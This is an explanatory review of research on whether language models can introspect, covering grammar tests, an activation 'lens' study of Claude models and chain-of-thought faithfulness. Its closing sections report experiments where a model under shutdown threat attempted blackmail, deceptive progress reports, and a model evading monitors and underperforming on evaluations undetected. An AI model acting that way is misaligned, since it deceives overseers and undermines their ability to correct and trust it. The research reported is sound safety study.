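In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to a prompt without giving the answers. They trained other models on the same data to predict the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, and their predictions changed when the researchers changed that behaviour. This is evidence of privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an observer with the same evidence lacks.

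But the information may only be about what the model will say. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could work out its answer silently and then read off whatever property it was asked about. Similarly, a person asked whether she would condemn Evan for dropping a man in front of a boxcar can imagine the case and notice her verdict. She may still not know that her verdict depends on his using the man as a means.

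### Statements about grammar

In grammar, a model's own standard can be measured directly. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, so researchers can check whether it gives "the dogs bark" a higher probability than "the dogs barks". They can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the two results agree, the model may be reporting its tacit knowledge, or it may be using what grammar books say, like Quine's Danish schoolboy.

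A second model with similar knowledge serves as the control. Suppose model A gives "The key to the cabinets are lost" a higher probability than the correct sentence, while model B does not. If A's statements about grammar depend on its own probabilities, A should be more likely than B to call the incorrect sentence grammatical. If A's statements match B's probabilities as well as they match A's, they probably come from something the two models share, such as general knowledge of English.

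Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested open models, whose probabilities anyone can measure, and found no privileged access of this kind. This need not contradict *Looking Inward*, since Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves. Also, whether a sentence is grammatical is a question about English, not about the model, so a model could sensibly answer it from descriptions of grammar in its training data and ignore its own probabilities. The result therefore shows that a model's answers about grammaticality are poor evidence about its tacit grammar, but it does not rule out that training could improve them.

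### Contents that a model can put into words

Another approach is to look inside a model for information it could report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain run without awareness, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read.

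Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds what a model's activations dispose it to say:

1. At a given layer, calculate how a small change in each activation would affect the model's final activations, both at that point in the text and later.
2. Average these effects over a thousand texts.
3. Apply the average effects to the activations that a new text produces, and convert the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary.

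If h stands for the activations at the layer and h′ for the final activations, the second step computes

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

Suppose a layer has two activations, with values of 2 and 1. On average, each unit of the first activation raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 and the score of "ant" by 0.3, while each unit of the second raises "spider" by 0.5 and lowers "ant" by 0.1. Leaving out some rescaling, "spider" scores (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.9 and "ant" scores (2 × 0.3) − (1 × 0.1) = 0.5, so "spider" is first in the list.

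The averaging matters because an activation can lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. The average picks out content that the model is generally disposed to put into words, even if it never does so in the present text. Each word has its own direction in the activations. About 25 of these directions are active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

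The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". This is not surprising, since the method looks for directions that affect what the model says. Changing something the model uses but never says is more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 two-step questions with Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

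The model seems to have used the animal to find the number, even if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", because exchanging the animals took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the numbers did. The researchers also represented the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging the activations from many prompts that implied it. They then divided this representation into a part made of the lens's directions and a remainder. The lens's part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens's part fixed.

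A single exchange, replacing "France" with "China", also changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. When an exchange works, it comes closer to Evans's example than edits about the Eiffel Tower do, because one state contributes the same element to judgments with different contents.

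### What the model uses but does not report

Gurnee and colleagues also found processing that does not depend on these reportable contents. They gave the model passages in a language that nobody named, and exchanged the direction for that language with another. For a Spanish passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Before | After exchanging Spanish with French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
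| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The passage in the last row contained a French sentence, which the model still detected after the exchange. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

An experiment on line lengths is closer to what philosophers mean by tacit knowledge. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have used information about their length. But no number appeared in the list, and exchanging numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the list and the model answered 46. The same exchange then changed its answer to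 65.

Grammar gave a similar result. The model correctly continued a story in the past tense without "past" appearing in the list, but the word appeared when the researchers asked when the events took place. A question can therefore make tacit content explicit.

The researchers removed the ten most active directions at each point in the text to see how much of the model's behavior depends on reportable contents in general. They left in any word the model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning and not its speech. Even with the most extensive removal, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were acceptable English, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. If judgments of acceptability don't depend on reportable contents, it is less surprising that Song and colleagues found no privileged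 access to grammar, although they studied different models.

The lens lists single words, so in Chalmers's terms it finds concepts, not propositions, let alone principles. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the list in that order. The list does not show how the model got from one number to the next, so a model might truthfully report that it reached 21 first and still falsely say that it carried a digit.

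Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the lists make no sense, that the lens misses contents that have no one-word name, and that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on reportable contents. Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The study had some outside scrutiny while in progress, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recount in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

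### Stating principles and acting on them

If a model uses the same representations to reason and to report, teaching it what to say about a situation should also change what it does in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They took records of unfinished tasks, added a question such as whether the model should be thinking about any principles, and trained it only on a reply that applied ethical principles to the case. They then tested the model without asking it to reflect.

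One test put the model in the position of an agent that had invented a software bug and now had to summarise its progress. In the other, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden aim to deceive. A score of 0 means full honesty and 1 means full deception:

| | Original model | After training | After training, with directions for ethical words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
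| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions had no effect on the original model, so it undid what the training had achieved. In the second, it also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score to 0.48, so the effect is less specific to the training. The first test is good evidence that contents such as "honest" and "ethical" helped cause the improvement. But because the researchers removed directions for 176 words, they cannot tell whether the model follows any particular principle it learned to state. The result fits the view, which Saunders attributes to Horgan and Timmons, that people absorb the conclusions of earlier reasoning and later judge without repeating that reasoning.

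A model can also argue for a choice it did not make. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply, choosing the option it normally rejects. In 88% of cases the model argued for this option, although "BUT" was prominent among its reportable contents. When the opening contained a factual error, or a choice that plainly did not suit the person concerned, the model defended it only 3% of the time. Someone who read only the argument for cheaper food would take it for the reason behind the choice, much as interviewers can mistake a confabulated reason for a real one.

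### Is written reasoning a faithful report?

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers, called a chain of thought, has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards because the model can use it to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 does this. When they removed reportable contents, the model lost much less of its ability to solve maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. It seems to have used the written steps to do work that it would otherwise have done internally.

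A model can rely on its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced it. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours answer C, and the model then switches from B to C. If the model's reasoning discusses only the merits of C, that reasoning is not a faithful report. Plunkett and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always reflect the factors behind an answer. They add that even when a model correctly mentions such a factor, this may not show self-knowledge, because the model could infer from common sense that a professor's opinion would influence it.

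Interventions can show whether a reason the model wrote down affected its behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI assistant learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore been one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused on ethical grounds in the large majority of runs.

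Written reasoning may be becoming less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what it is doing by reading its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing "a substantial decrease". OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors in sabotage tasks.

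Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a model could reveal that it plans to cheat and still be wrong about why, or give a true but incomplete account that hides the plan. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. But a model with more control over its written reasoning can more easily leave out what guides it, so an observer has less reason to assume the text is complete.

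OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Many judgments that depend on tacit knowledge need little reasoning. If a model cannot solve a long problem without notes, its notes have to contain something it uses. But a model may be able to judge in a single step that a sentence is ungrammatical or that pushing a man off a footbridge is wrong. If so, it can write a false explanation of how it reached the verdict without making the verdict less accurate.
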